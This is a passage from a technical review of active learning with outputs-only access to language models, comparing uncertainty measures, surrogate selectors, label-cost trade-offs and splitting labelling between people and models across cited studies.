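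On multiple-choice questions, which are closest to ordinary labelling, TopK reached 0.80 with one call, while semantic entropy reached 0.69 with five. Entropy is zero when a model repeats the same misconception in all five answers, and having only a few options produces many ties. T3 and UF, two methods designed for fixed options, did best, at 0.86. T3 asks the model to argue for each option, then shows it all the arguments and asks for probabilities, which takes five calls for four options. UF combines the entropy of the samples with a test of whether the model returns to an option after being offered an alternative. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' preference for entropy, because they compared only measures based on repeated generation.

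Calibration results are harder to compare. Several sampling measures produce scores that aren't probabilities, so Wang and Zhang reserved 50 questions with known answers in each dataset for tuning, which included converting those scores to probabilities. A developer would have to pay for those labels. More samples can make calibration worse when a model is already accurate. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's calibration error for plain stated confidence rose from 1 point with one answer to 11 with five, probably because a few stray answers pulled its confidence below its accuracy. SteerConf's error on the same dataset was 44 points, although the model got 96% of the questions right.

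The benchmark gives limited guidance on how many samples to draw. All its tables use five. In a chart for Qwen3-4B, AUROC generally rises with more samples for the sampling measures but fluctuates without a steady gain for stated confidence. Extra samples should bring diminishing returns, since halving the standard error of an answer's share takes four times as many calls. That error is at most 0.22 with five samples and 0.11 with twenty. At the prices assumed earlier, running the 25-call test of different wordings on 10,000 examples would cost about $25 with GPT-6 Luna or $500 with GPT-6.1 Sol, five times as much as a five-call measure.

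These figures apply to questions with a single answer to check. An agent's sequence of actions requires other measures, which are part of checking deployed systems.

### Ranking errors and ranking labels

AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The benchmark doesn't test whether the score ranks examples by how useful their labels would be for training, which is what selection requires.

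Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages and gets 100 wrong. Eighty errors are on ambiguous messages, and the other 20 involve a type of threat missing from the training data. Score X puts the 80 ambiguous errors first and scatters the 20 threats at random among the correct answers. Its AUROC is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Score Y puts the threats first and scatters the ambiguous errors at random, for an AUROC of 0.6.

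If 80 messages can be labelled, X selects only messages whose labels would improve the model very little. The first 20 messages Y selects include every example of the new threat. X would score much higher on a benchmark of error detection, but a developer who wanted to improve the model should choose Y.

AUROC also penalises an uncertainty measure when the model guesses correctly by luck. If a model's answers to a message split 3–2 and the majority happens to be right, a high uncertainty score lowers AUROC, although a label could still resolve the inconsistency. AUROC also treats examples separately, so flagging 20 near-copies of one mistake counts as 20 successes, even if one label would correct them all. Finding out whether any of these scores reduces the number of labels needed requires selection experiments that compare it with the random baseline.

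## Selecting through a second model

Repeated answers and stated confidence don't help much if the opaque model answers almost everything with the same confidence. Collecting them can also be too expensive, and each call may send private data to another company. In these cases, a selector can use a second model it can inspect, such as a small classifier, a public embedding model or another language model. This assumes that examples useful to one model are also useful to another, which isn't always true.

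### Training a surrogate on labels or on answers

A developer can train a surrogate on human labels or on the opaque model's answers. Suppose the shop has 1,000 human labels, and the opaque model has classified all 50,000 messages. A surrogate trained on those labels will be uncertain about messages unlike the labelled ones, even if the opaque model handles them well.

A surrogate trained on the 50,000 answers will copy the opaque model's mistakes. If the opaque model confidently classifies refund requests as orders, the surrogate will learn to do the same and won't flag them. It will mostly be uncertain about messages near the border between two of the opaque model's answers. To find the refund requests, the selector could look for messages that the opaque model and the surrogate trained on human labels classify differently. This works only if those labels include some refund requests.

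Copying the opaque model also takes model calls. *AID* (Hoang, Hong and colleagues, 2021) considers a hospital that wants a local copy of an outside disease-prediction service and has to limit how many patient records it sends. To choose the records, AID compares the two models on those already sent and trains a separate classifier to predict which others they will disagree on. It doesn't choose by the copy's uncertainty, which Hoang and colleagues argue doesn't reliably show where the copy differs from the service. AID uses the service's probabilities, but a selector with access only to answers could train the same kind of classifier on whether the answers match.

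If a developer retrains the opaque model after every batch, its scores for the whole pool go out of date each time. Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, found that most of the pool doesn't need rescoring every round. By the sixth round on a set of news articles, 92% of the examples that a full search would select had been among the most uncertain tenth of the pool in the previous round. So they rescored mainly that tenth, plus a small sample of the rest, which made scoring about ten times faster without reducing accuracy. They still scored the whole pool in the first few rounds, when uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

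### Approximate gradients for a malware detector

BADGE, the method that selects uncertain and varied examples by their gradients, can't be applied directly to a random forest, which has no gradients. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, get around this by using a linear classifier as a surrogate. In a linear classifier, the gradient for each class is the list of input features multiplied by the error in that class's probability. They put the detector's own scores into this formula:

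$$\psi_i(x) = \big(f_i(x) - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x) = i]\big)\,x.$$

Here $x$ is the list of a program's features, $f_i(x)$ is the detector's score for class $i$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class it predicts. The bracketed 1 equals 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other. The algorithm runs each time a new batch of programs arrives:

1. The detector gives each new program a score for being malware.
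2. The selector pretends that the detector's prediction is correct and computes $\psi$ for both classes.
3. It draws a batch using BADGE's rule, which favours programs whose gradients are far from those already drawn.
4. Analysts label the batch as malicious or harmless.
5. The developer adds these labels to the training set and retrains the detector.

Suppose an app has 60 features, each coded as 1, and a malware score of 0.6. Its gradient has a squared length of $60 \times (0.4^2 + 0.4^2) = 19.2$. With a score of 0.99, the squared length would be only 0.012, so the draw will usually favour the uncertain app. But the length also grows with the number of features. An app with 600 features and a score of 0.9 has a squared length of 12, although the detector is fairly sure about it. Another problem is that the batch may include two near-copies with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, because their pretended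 labels differ and their gradients therefore point in opposite directions.

Minnei and colleagues tested this on 137,500 Android apps in quarterly batches and on a collection of 1.5 million Windows files in monthly batches. They compared several selection rules that each labelled between 1% and 10% of every batch. The table shows average F1 scores for a random forest, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware that the detector catches.)

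| Selection rule | Android, 1% labelled | Android, 2% | Android, 10% | Windows, 1% | Windows, 5% | Windows, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 78.0 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 76.7 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| BADGE with approximate gradients | 80.1 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Entropy | 78.4 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 68.3 | 85.3 | 90.4 |
| Core-set selection | 76.0 | 75.6 | 81.8 | 64.8 | 74.1 | 82.1 |

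Without any new labels, the forest scored 78.1 on Android and 66.3 on Windows. With every program labelled, it scored 86.1 and 91.4.

Minnei and colleagues say that their techniques can cut labelling costs by up to 90% compared with labelling everything. The saving over random choice is smaller but still large. On Android, BADGE did better with 2% of the data labelled than random choice did with 10%, a saving of more than 80%. On Windows, BADGE needed half as many labels to match random choice. Entropy needed more labels to work well, and with 1% of the data labelled on Windows it was 8 points worse than random choice.

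This method needs the detector's scores. If the detector returns only "malware" or "harmless", its score is effectively 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, so $\psi$ is zero for every program. A selector could instead train a linear classifier on the detector's answers and use that classifier's probabilities in the formula. Minnei and colleagues did not test this approach, and it would have the same blind spots as any surrogate trained on answers.

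### Spreading labels with public embeddings

A public embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together. The selector can use these distances to spread labels across the pool, without making any calls to the opaque model. The simplest rule is core-set selection, also called greedy k-centre:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, \text{pool}} \; \min_{z \,\in\, \text{labelled}} \; d(x, z).$$

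Core-set selection favours isolated examples, as the castle example showed. That may be why it did badly on malware, where Minnei and colleagues measured distances between lists of program features. On the Windows data, with 1% labelled, it produced a worse detector than no retraining.

Vote-K, a 2022 method by Su and colleagues for choosing worked examples for prompts, favours crowded regions instead. It links each example to its nearest neighbours in a graph. A candidate's score is the sum of the votes of its unlabelled neighbours, and a neighbour's vote shrinks with each labelled example that it is already linked to:

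$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{unlabelled neighbours of } u} \rho^{-n(v)},$$

where $n(v)$ is the number of labelled examples linked to $v$, and $\rho$ is greater than 1. Suppose $\rho$ is 10. A message with 30 unlabelled neighbours, of which 25 are linked to one labelled example, scores $5 + 25 \times 0.1 = 7.5$. A message with 12 neighbours that have no such links scores 12, so Vote-K picks it first. In its full form, Vote-K uses the graph for only the first part of the budget, then relies on the language model's confidence, which it calculates from token probabilities. With outputs-only access, the selector can use the graph for the whole budget.

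Cover-ICL also uses a graph of neighbours, but it first marks the examples that are hard for the language model. It then picks a set of examples whose neighbourhoods include as many of the hard ones as possible. Experiments have compared versions with and without the model's probabilities. If only the model's answers are available, a selector could run the model five times on each example and mark the example as hard when the answers disagree.

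A public language model such as BERT can also measure how unusual a text is. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, introduced ALPS, a method for choosing the first examples to label. It runs each sentence through BERT and records how poorly BERT predicts each of a random 15% of the tokens. It then groups the sentences by these scores into as many clusters as there are labels to request, and picks the sentence nearest the centre of each. In tests on four datasets, with 100 labels per round up to 1,000, ALPS generally gave the highest accuracy, especially in the early rounds.

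It is less clear why ALPS works. The method rescales every list to the same length, which removes most of the difference between a very surprising sentence and an ordinary one. Each number also belongs to a position in the sentence, so two sentences can share a cluster because their surprising words appear in the same places, even if the words are unrelated. A developer who wants a method that is easier to understand could instead cluster ordinary embeddings, one of Yuan and colleagues' baselines.

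### Learning which answers need a person

All the rules so far use a formula designed in advance. In *Active Learning for Black-Box Semantic Role Labeling with Neural Factors*, Wang, Chiticariu and Li (2017) instead trained a neural network to select examples. Their task was to label who did what in a sentence. In "Ms. Haag plays Elianti", for example, the system must label "Ms. Haag" as the one who plays. Two of the three systems they used were finished programs that didn't expose their internals.

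Their selector is a classifier that reads a sentence and the system's predicted label, and predicts whether that label is correct. It learns this from a small set of sentences with known labels. In each round, the labels that it judges correct go straight into the training set. People correct a random sample of the rest, and the developer retrains the system. (Wang, Chiticariu and Li simulated the people with labels from an existing dataset.)

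The classifier was right about 94% to 95% of the time. But a classifier that approved every label would probably have scored about as high, because the initial systems predicted between 82% and 90% of the labels correctly on the main test set.

The final systems improved, but much of the gain didn't come from human labels. The table shows F1 scores on the main test set:

| System | Initial | With approved labels only | With human labels too | With the full training set |
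|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 83.5 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| CLEAR | 75.9 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| K-SRL | 84.8 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 89.3 |

Labels that nobody had checked accounted for roughly 60% to 75% of the improvement. The random baseline used none of them, so its lower score doesn't show that the classifier chose better examples for people to label. On K-SRL, which outputs its confidence, uncertainty sampling also used only human labels and ended 0.74 points ahead of the learned rule.

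Adding unchecked labels can make a model worse when the data change over time. Minnei and colleagues found that retraining a malware detector only on its own confident predictions was worse than not retraining it. Adding those predictions helped when analysts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the new programs.

A developer with 500 answers from a closed language model, each marked right or wrong, could train a similar classifier that takes only the text of the questions and answers as input. But it would rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, rather than by how useful their labels would be.

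### Asking a language model to choose

A project may start with no labels for training a surrogate. *ActiveLLM* (Bayer, Lutz and Reuter, 2026) uses a language model such as GPT-4, o1, Llama 3 or Mistral Large to choose which texts people should label, then trains a much smaller BERT classifier on those labels. The language model chooses texts using information it already has about language and the task, so it doesn't need a partly trained classifier.

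Bayer and colleagues report that ActiveLLM beat traditional active learning methods when there were few labels. It also improved three methods for learning from a few examples, including SetFit. The 2024 preprint by Bayer and Reuter had treated SetFit as a competitor, which ActiveLLM outperformed. The newer comparison is more useful to a developer, who can use the two together. ActiveLLM can also choose later batches or provide the first batch for another active learning method.

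This approach can take very few model calls. A pool of 10,000 messages with 60 tokens each is 600,000 tokens, which would fit in one prompt for a model with a million-token context window. But the list of chosen messages has no scores, and the model may favour messages in certain parts of a long prompt. A developer could check for this by shuffling the pool and asking again. If the two lists have little in common, the choice depends heavily on the order, and random selection might do just as well.

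### Transfer between models

Researchers have used models that need little compute to choose examples for models that need more since at least 1994, when Lewis and Catlett used a simple statistical classifier to choose examples for a decision tree. Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on neural networks in *Selection via Proxy*. In one experiment, a 20-layer image network chose which examples to label for a 164-layer network. The small network reached 7.6% error after 26 minutes of training, while the large one took four hours to reach 5.1%. The large network still did about as well when trained on examples the small network chose as on examples it chose itself.

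Coleman and colleagues also found that this happened because the two networks ranked the images by uncertainty about as similarly as two training runs of the same network did. On Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, a very simple text classifier chose examples for a 29-layer network up to 41.9 times faster than the network could. Training the network on those examples gave up to 14% fewer errors than training it on randomly chosen ones. On reviews rated from one to five stars, neither model's choices beat random choice, so there was no benefit to transfer.

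Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, got much worse results. They tried three kinds of text classifier on four datasets, and had each classifier choose training examples for itself and for the others. Classifiers trained on their own choices beat random choice in 60.9% of the comparisons, but those trained on another classifier's choices did so in only 37.5%.

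In one of the worst cases, a classifier of customer reviews reached 74.1% accuracy with random examples but only 65.2% with examples chosen by a committee of classifiers of another type. The type that had chosen those examples also did worse with them, scoring 65.4% compared with 68.0% for random choice, so poor transfer wasn't the only problem. Transfer was much more reliable for finding names of people and places in text, where the chosen examples consistently beat random ones.

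The experiments differ in how many labels the choosing model had. Coleman and colleagues labelled between 10% and 50% of their datasets, or at least 5,000 images. In the customer review test, Lowell and colleagues labelled only about 300 to 600 reviews. Models trained on so few labels are likely to differ more in which examples get uncertain predictions.

Tsvigun and colleagues' results suggest that the relationship between the models also matters, perhaps more than their size. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and BERT performed no worse with DistilBERT's selections than with its own. ELECTRA, a model from a different family, performed worse with selections from either DistilBERT or the full-sized BERT than with its own.

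Their remedy is to train BERT on human labels for the examples DistilBERT chose, have BERT label the rest of the pool, and remove the labels that look wrong. ELECTRA then trains on the human labels and the remaining BERT labels, and usually does at least as well as when it chooses its own examples. This doesn't show that DistilBERT's choices suit ELECTRA, because the method makes up for a poor match between the models by giving ELECTRA far more training data. A language model whose outputs are all that can be seen could also write the extra labels, since that step needs only answers.

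Researchers have also tested surrogates on large language models. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that larger surrogates select better data in all four model families tested. In a few cases, a surrogate selected better data than the target model did, so a perfect imitation of the target isn't always the best selector. These results are only indirect evidence about which examples people should label, because the data already had labels and the surrogates used gradients that depend on them.

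When examples are chosen for a test, their labels are used to measure the model instead of training it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) finds that small surrogate models can be used to choose useful test examples for larger models, even if the surrogate learns once from examples in its prompt and then stays fixed.

A developer using a closed language model may not be able to get a smaller model from the same family, so it would be sensible to check how well a surrogate matches before paying for many labels. The developer could take 200 random examples from the pool, collect five answers to each from the opaque model, and see whether the surrogate is also uncertain about the examples with the most varied answers. At the prices assumed earlier, the 1,000 calls would cost about $0.10 on GPT-6 Luna or $2 on GPT-6.1 Sol. A weak match would be a good reason to use random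 selection. Even a strong match wouldn't prove that the surrogate's choices save labels, since both models could be uncertain about the same ambiguous examples.

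## Human labels saved in training experiments

Selecting examples by repeated answers, stated confidence or surrogates saves human labels only if training on those examples improves a model more than training on the same number of random ones. Very few experiments have tested this with access only to a model's outputs. In the most direct test, choosing by uncertainty raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Other studies report much larger savings, but they had more access to the model or changed several things at once.

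### Twenty worked examples for a prompt

The direct test comes mostly from Amazon Web Services. Krasheninnikov, Afolabi and colleagues, in *Beyond Grey-Box Assumptions*, worked with frozen language models that learn only from examples in the prompt. They used seven models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and six public datasets, which covered news topics, types of question, the sentiment of film reviews, and the relation between two sentences. With outputs-only access, the experiment had five steps:

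1. The model answers every example in the pool five times at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The selector scores each example by how many different answers it got (the distinct-answer rate).
3. A selection rule picks 20 examples, and the experiment reveals their labels.
4. For each test question, an embedding model finds the five most similar of these 20 examples, which go into the prompt.
5. The model answers the test question.

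They also ran a version with score access, in which token probabilities replaced the repeated answers. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

| Selection rule | Repeated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 58.78 | 54.82 |
| Most uncertain | 59.22 | 54.22 |
| Vote-K | 58.27 | 55.28 |
| Vote-K without uncertainty | 58.33 | 52.93 |
| Cover-ICL | 58.25 | 56.31 |

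With repeated answers, picking the most uncertain examples was on average 0.44 points better than random choice across six datasets. The rule was 3.0 points ahead on news topics but did worse than random choice on three of the other five datasets, and its average lead disappears without the news topics. The order of the rules also depends on how the results are averaged. Cover-ICL is 0.5 points behind random choice in the first set of averages but 0.3 points ahead in a second set, which is taken by model and leaves out the question-type dataset. The results have no error bars, so differences this small could easily be noise.

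The budget was 20 labels throughout, so there are no learning curves from which to calculate how many labels were saved by choosing uncertain examples. We can't tell whether random choice would have needed 21 labels or 40 to get the same results.

The two columns look like a measure of what token probabilities are worth, but they can't be compared directly. The probabilities came from base models, which have only learned to continue text. The repeated answers came from instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training in following requests. While scoring the pool, the base models saw five labelled examples in every prompt and the instruction-tuned models saw none. (At test time, both saw five.)

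Accuracy differed widely between the two sets of models and prompts even for the random baseline, which uses no uncertainty scores. On film reviews, it was 67.4% with the base models and 81.3% with the instruction-tuned ones. On question types, it was 43.6% with the base models and 23.4% with the instruction-tuned ones, whose prompts worked badly on this task. A fair comparison would use the same model and prompt throughout, and rank the pool once by token probabilities and once by repeated answers.

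The base models also used extra labels that a developer would have to pay for. Each scoring prompt included five random training examples with known labels, and these changed from one pool example to the next. Scoring 100 pool examples could therefore use up to 500 labels on top of the budget of 20.

Cover-ICL's gain with token probabilities is also less reliable than it looks. Averaged across models, it beat random choice by 2.6 points, but more than 60% of that gain came from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy rose from 60.1% to 71.4%.

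### Choosing prompt examples from activations

Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples can be selected better with access to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They took about 1,000 candidate examples from each of four datasets and placed each candidate as the only example before every test question. This required more than three million prompts on one dataset. For each candidate, they recorded the model's accuracy and summaries of its activations, such as their average size, variance and largest single value.

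Summaries of the model's activations only weakly predicted which examples were useful. The strongest rank correlation between a candidate's score on a summary and the accuracy it produced was about 0.33, and many were below 0.1. In a test on science questions, none of the summaries picked out the best example. Changing which tokens the model could attend to didn't help, and neither did moving from models with 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

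Better selection could have helped, because the choice of example changed accuracy a lot, and some examples made the model do worse than it did with none. Osman and colleagues suspect that each activation mixes many features, so simple summaries lose the useful information. They only used prompts with one example, and they didn't test gradients or token probabilities. But for this task, seeing activations doesn't yet seem to give a developer much of an advantage.

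### Human and GPT-5.2 labels for hate speech

Labels can also be used to train a separate, smaller classifier. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They collected 277,902 comments from the accounts of political parties and used a Llama model to remove those that weren't about immigration, which left 25,974. People labelled 5,000 of these. Of the labelled comments, 3,800 were available for training, and the rest were used for development and testing.

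Each active learning run started with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. Hakimi and colleagues tried entropy, BALD, core-set selection and BADGE on four classifiers, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. GPT-5.2 only supplied labels. All the selection scores came from the classifier being trained, so the selector had internal access to it.

They conclude that no rule reliably beat random choice. The table shows their results for one classifier, ModernGBERT. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.)

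| Training labels | Labelled by | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530, random | People | $44 | 0.677 |
| 530, chosen by entropy | People | $44 | 0.703 |
| 3,800 | People | $316 | 0.726 |
| 3,800 | GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 |
| 24,774 | GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 |

"No reliable gain" may slightly understate entropy's benefit. With human labels, entropy scored 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than random choice on all four classifiers. A small lead can save many labels. If ModernGBERT's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels, random choice would need about 1,500 labels to match entropy's 0.703, so entropy would have saved almost 1,000. ModernGBERT was the most favourable of the four classifiers, though, and on another, entropy scored 0.704 and random choice 0.702. Core-set selection and BADGE did worse than random choice.

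The bigger saving came from replacing human training labels with labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28 for the whole pool. Three of the four classifiers performed better when trained on these labels than on 3,800 human labels. The fourth scored 0.740 with human labels and 0.718 with GPT-5.2 labels. People still provided the test labels.

The price comparison somewhat overstates the cost of human labels. Hakimi and colleagues divide the study's total of $416 by 5,000 comments to get $0.083 per label. But several people labelled each of the 1,200 development and test comments, so the $416 bought about 8,150 separate judgements at about $0.05 each. At that price, the 3,800 training labels would cost about $194, which is seven times the cost of GPT-5.2's labels, not eleven.

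The wording of the question also mattered. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2 were 1.8 to 5.0 points worse when the model was asked only whether a comment was hostile than when it was asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. People had also needed the two separate questions, because in a pilot with the single question they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

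### When sampling costs more than it saves

A developer who selects by repeated answers pays for human labels and for model calls. The total cost is

$$C = n_{\text{labels}} \times p_{\text{label}} + n_{\text{calls}} \times p_{\text{call}},$$

where $n$ is the number of each and $p$ is its price. The random baseline makes no model calls, so selection pays for itself only if

$$\text{label saving} \times p_{\text{label}} > n_{\text{calls}} \times p_{\text{call}}.$$

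At Hakimi and colleagues' prices, sampling five answers per comment to choose which comments to label would cost more than it saves. GPT-5.2 labelled each of the 25,974 comments once for $28, so five answers per comment would take 129,870 calls and cost about $140. A developer planning to buy 530 random labels would spend $44 on them, so even a selection rule that made all of them unnecessary would lose $96. On the optimistic estimate, entropy would save almost 1,000 labels, worth about $81, which is still less than the cost of sampling.

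The developer could score only 2,000 comments, drawn at random. Five answers cost about half a cent per comment, so the price of one human label pays for scoring 15 comments. Scoring the 2,000 would cost about $11, and selection would need to save about 130 labels to break even. A higher label price would change the result far more. If a lawyer labelled the comments at $5 each, saving 28 labels would cover the cost of scoring the entire pool.

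The formula leaves out delays. If the model has to retrain after every batch, people wait between batches, and an expert who is available for one afternoon may not be available for ten short sessions. The formula also leaves out the value of the model's answers as training labels. Someone who has paid for five answers to every comment already has a label for each one.

### Dividing labels between people and a model

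That suggests a different use for uncertainty, in which the model labels the examples that it answers consistently and people label the rest. A simple version has four steps:

1. Ask the model for five answers to each example.
2. If all five match, accept that answer as the label.
3. Otherwise, send the example to a person.
4. Have people check a random sample of the accepted labels, then train on everything.

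Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2024), in *Enhancing Text Classification through LLM-Driven Active Learning and Human Annotation*, tested a closely related method with GPT-3.5. They used the model's stated confidence instead of repeated answers, and sent an example to a person if the confidence was below a threshold. The table shows costs and F1 scores when half of each dataset had labels.

| Who labels | Film reviews | Fake news | Film genres |
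|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 only | $2; 0.963 | $8; 0.904 | $4; 0.434 |
| People below 70% confidence | $442; 0.978 | $41; 0.903 | $32; 0.436 |
| People below 80% | $1,152; 0.980 | $188; 0.924 | $348; 0.536 |
| People below 90% | $1,874; 0.980 | $2,157; 0.987 | $1,354; 0.827 |
| People only | $2,116; 0.980 | $7,045; 0.979 | $3,725; 0.844 |

On film reviews, a confidence threshold of 70% was nearly as good as using only human labels and cost 79% less. On the other two datasets, the same threshold was no better than using GPT-3.5 alone, because the model was rarely less than 70% confident, even when it was wrong. Fake news needed a threshold of 90%, which cut the cost by 69%. A developer can't know the right threshold for a new task without some human labels to test it on.

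The high F1 scores may be inflated, because Rouzegar and Makrehchi describe removing low-confidence examples from an evaluation set as the loop went on. If the table's scores come from that set, they would rise even if the classifier learned nothing, so it's safer to compare the rows with each other than to rely on any single score. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

*Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only 50 human labels. Five small open models then label everything the selector picks. The system records the share of each model's repeated answers that went to each label, as well as the model's scores for the labels. A small model trained on the 50 human-labelled examples combines the shares and scores. A label gets less weight in training if it differs from the classifier's prediction. Qi and colleagues report results comparable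 to human labelling. A developer who can see only the models' outputs would have the shares but not the scores. If the developer had money for a few more human labels, people could label the examples where the labels and predictions differ, instead of the system giving those labels less weight.

All these schemes can miss an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives five matching answers to 8,500 of 10,000 messages, and 6% of those answers are wrong. People label the other 1,500, but 510 wrong labels go into the training set. A check of 200 accepted labels would find about 12 errors, which puts the error rate between about 3% and 10%.

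Such errors tend to have something in common, so the classifier learns them as a rule. On comments about border control, Hakimi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave the hostile label 49 percentage points more often than people did. Qwen3.5, from a different company, did so 55 points more often, so comparing the two models wouldn't have revealed the problem. The topic was rare enough to have little effect on the overall scores. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident in their mistakes. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Selecting low-confidence examples for a later round of labelling would therefore miss more of these mistakes.

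### Two reports of much larger savings

Google's advertising team claims the largest savings. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method for finding ads that break its rules:

1. A language model labels a large set of ads from a written description, for example of clickbait.
2. The selector clusters the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled benign separately, and looks for clusters that overlap.
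3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts.
4. The developer splits the experts' labels at random into two sets, one to measure how well the model agrees with the experts and one to fine-tune it.
5. The loop repeats until the agreement stops improving.

Steps 1 to 3 use only the model's labels and some way to group similar ads, so they would work with outputs-only access and public embeddings, but fine-tuning needs more access.

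Krause and Chang compared fine-tuning on 250 to 450 expert labels with fine-tuning on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured each model's agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A model with 3.25 billion parameters scored 0.56 with the expert labels and 0.36 with the crowd labels on an easier task, and 0.38 and 0.23 on a harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters scored about the same with either set of labels.

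That is 220 to 400 times fewer training labels. The figure of 10,000 refers to larger models in production, for which the post gives no results. The reduction in labels doesn't mean an equal reduction in work, because pairs of experts rated the ads, and testing needed another 150 to 250.

More importantly, selection was only one of the things that changed. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts agreed with each other at about 0.8. Krause and Chang say they need expert agreement above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, so label quality matters a lot. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads broke the rules, compared with about 40% of the selected ones. The test ads also seem to have come from the same borderline cases as the experts' training labels, which would favour the model trained on those labels.

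The results do not include a model trained on a few hundred expert labels chosen without this method. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so 400 random ads would include at most about four, and a model trained on them would almost certainly do badly. A fairer baseline would draw half the ads at random from those that the first model labelled clickbait. If that did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from finding enough clickbait, and the search for similar pairs would add little.

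Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *ATGen*, changing only the choice of examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to answer trivia questions, using the dataset's own answers in place of human labels. The best selection rules needed 4% of the dataset to match the performance that random choice reached with more than 12%, saving about two-thirds of the labels. The same rules also beat random choice on school maths problems, reading comprehension and email summaries.

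Three rules did well on all four tasks. One of them, HUDS, needs token probabilities, which it combines with distances between embeddings. HADAS looks for signs of invented facts in the model's text, with the help of other models. Facility location uses only embeddings, and picks a set $S$ that makes

$$f(S) = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{pool}} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \text{similarity}(v, s)$$

as large as possible, so that every example in the pool has something similar in the set. HADAS and facility location could probably run with outputs-only access. Facility location also chooses everything before training starts, so people can label it all in one go. But the model that learned from the labels was open and small enough to fine-tune after each round, and the result may not carry over to a frozen model with examples in its prompt.

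Tsvigun and colleagues also tried labels from DeepSeek-R1. On trivia questions, selection saved about as many of these labels as human ones. On maths, selection still beat random choice, but every rule lost several points of accuracy because DeepSeek-R1 made mistakes.

### Why selection fails to beat random choice

Part of the explanation is that uncertain examples often have no stable label to learn. Hakimi and colleagues attribute many failures of active learning to the make-up of the pool, and their own data show how this can happen. On the most contested topics, two people gave a comment the same label only 56% to 69% of the time. If opinion is similarly divided on every comment within a topic, one person's label would go against the majority about a fifth to a third of the time. Only one person labelled each of the 3,800 training comments. Random selection covers both easy and contested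 topics, whereas selecting for uncertainty would probably concentrate labelling on the contested ones. Having three people label each of those comments would give better labels but triple the labelling cost.

Noise in the scores does similar damage. Suppose a model gives its preferred label 95% of the time on 9,000 messages and 60% of the time on another 1,000. With five answers each, about 2,040 of the easy messages and 910 of the uncertain ones will get at least one differing answer. If there are only two labels, all of these messages have the same distinct-answer rate, so 20 picks from them would include only about six uncertain ones. Picking only messages whose answers split 3–2 would raise that to about 15 without more model calls. Three of the six datasets in the Amazon study had two labels. The study also assigned a random label whenever a model's answer didn't contain one, so an example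 could look uncertain because the model had ignored the required format.

Tsvigun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which entropy, least confidence and core-set selection beat random choice for classification but not for text generation, where they sometimes did worse. A model can phrase a correct summary in many ways, so its uncertainty about the next word may be a poor guide to whether it needs another label.

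When the labelling budget is very small, there is little money to save, and selection can cost more than the labels. At Hakimi and colleagues' price, 20 labels cost $1.66. Scoring the roughly 120,000 news items in one of the Amazon study's datasets would take 600,000 model calls, or about $60 at the prices assumed earlier for GPT-6 Luna. Small budgets can also make the selection worse, because a model trained on few labels may estimate its own uncertainty badly. That may be why entropy did worse than random choice on the Windows malware until more files had labels. The Amazon study never tried a larger budget, so its results don't show whether its own was too small.

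A pool may also have been filtered already. GPT-5.2 classified about 22% of the comments in Hakimi and colleagues' filtered pool as hostile, and found none about immigration in a check of 500 comments that the filter had removed. That implies a rate of about 2% in the original collection. A random sample of 530 comments would include about 115 hostile ones if drawn from the filtered pool, but only 11 if drawn from the original collection. The filter cost $6 and gave random sampling most of the benefit of a good selection rule. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to unfiltered pools, and Lewis and Gale's very large savings came from very rare topics.

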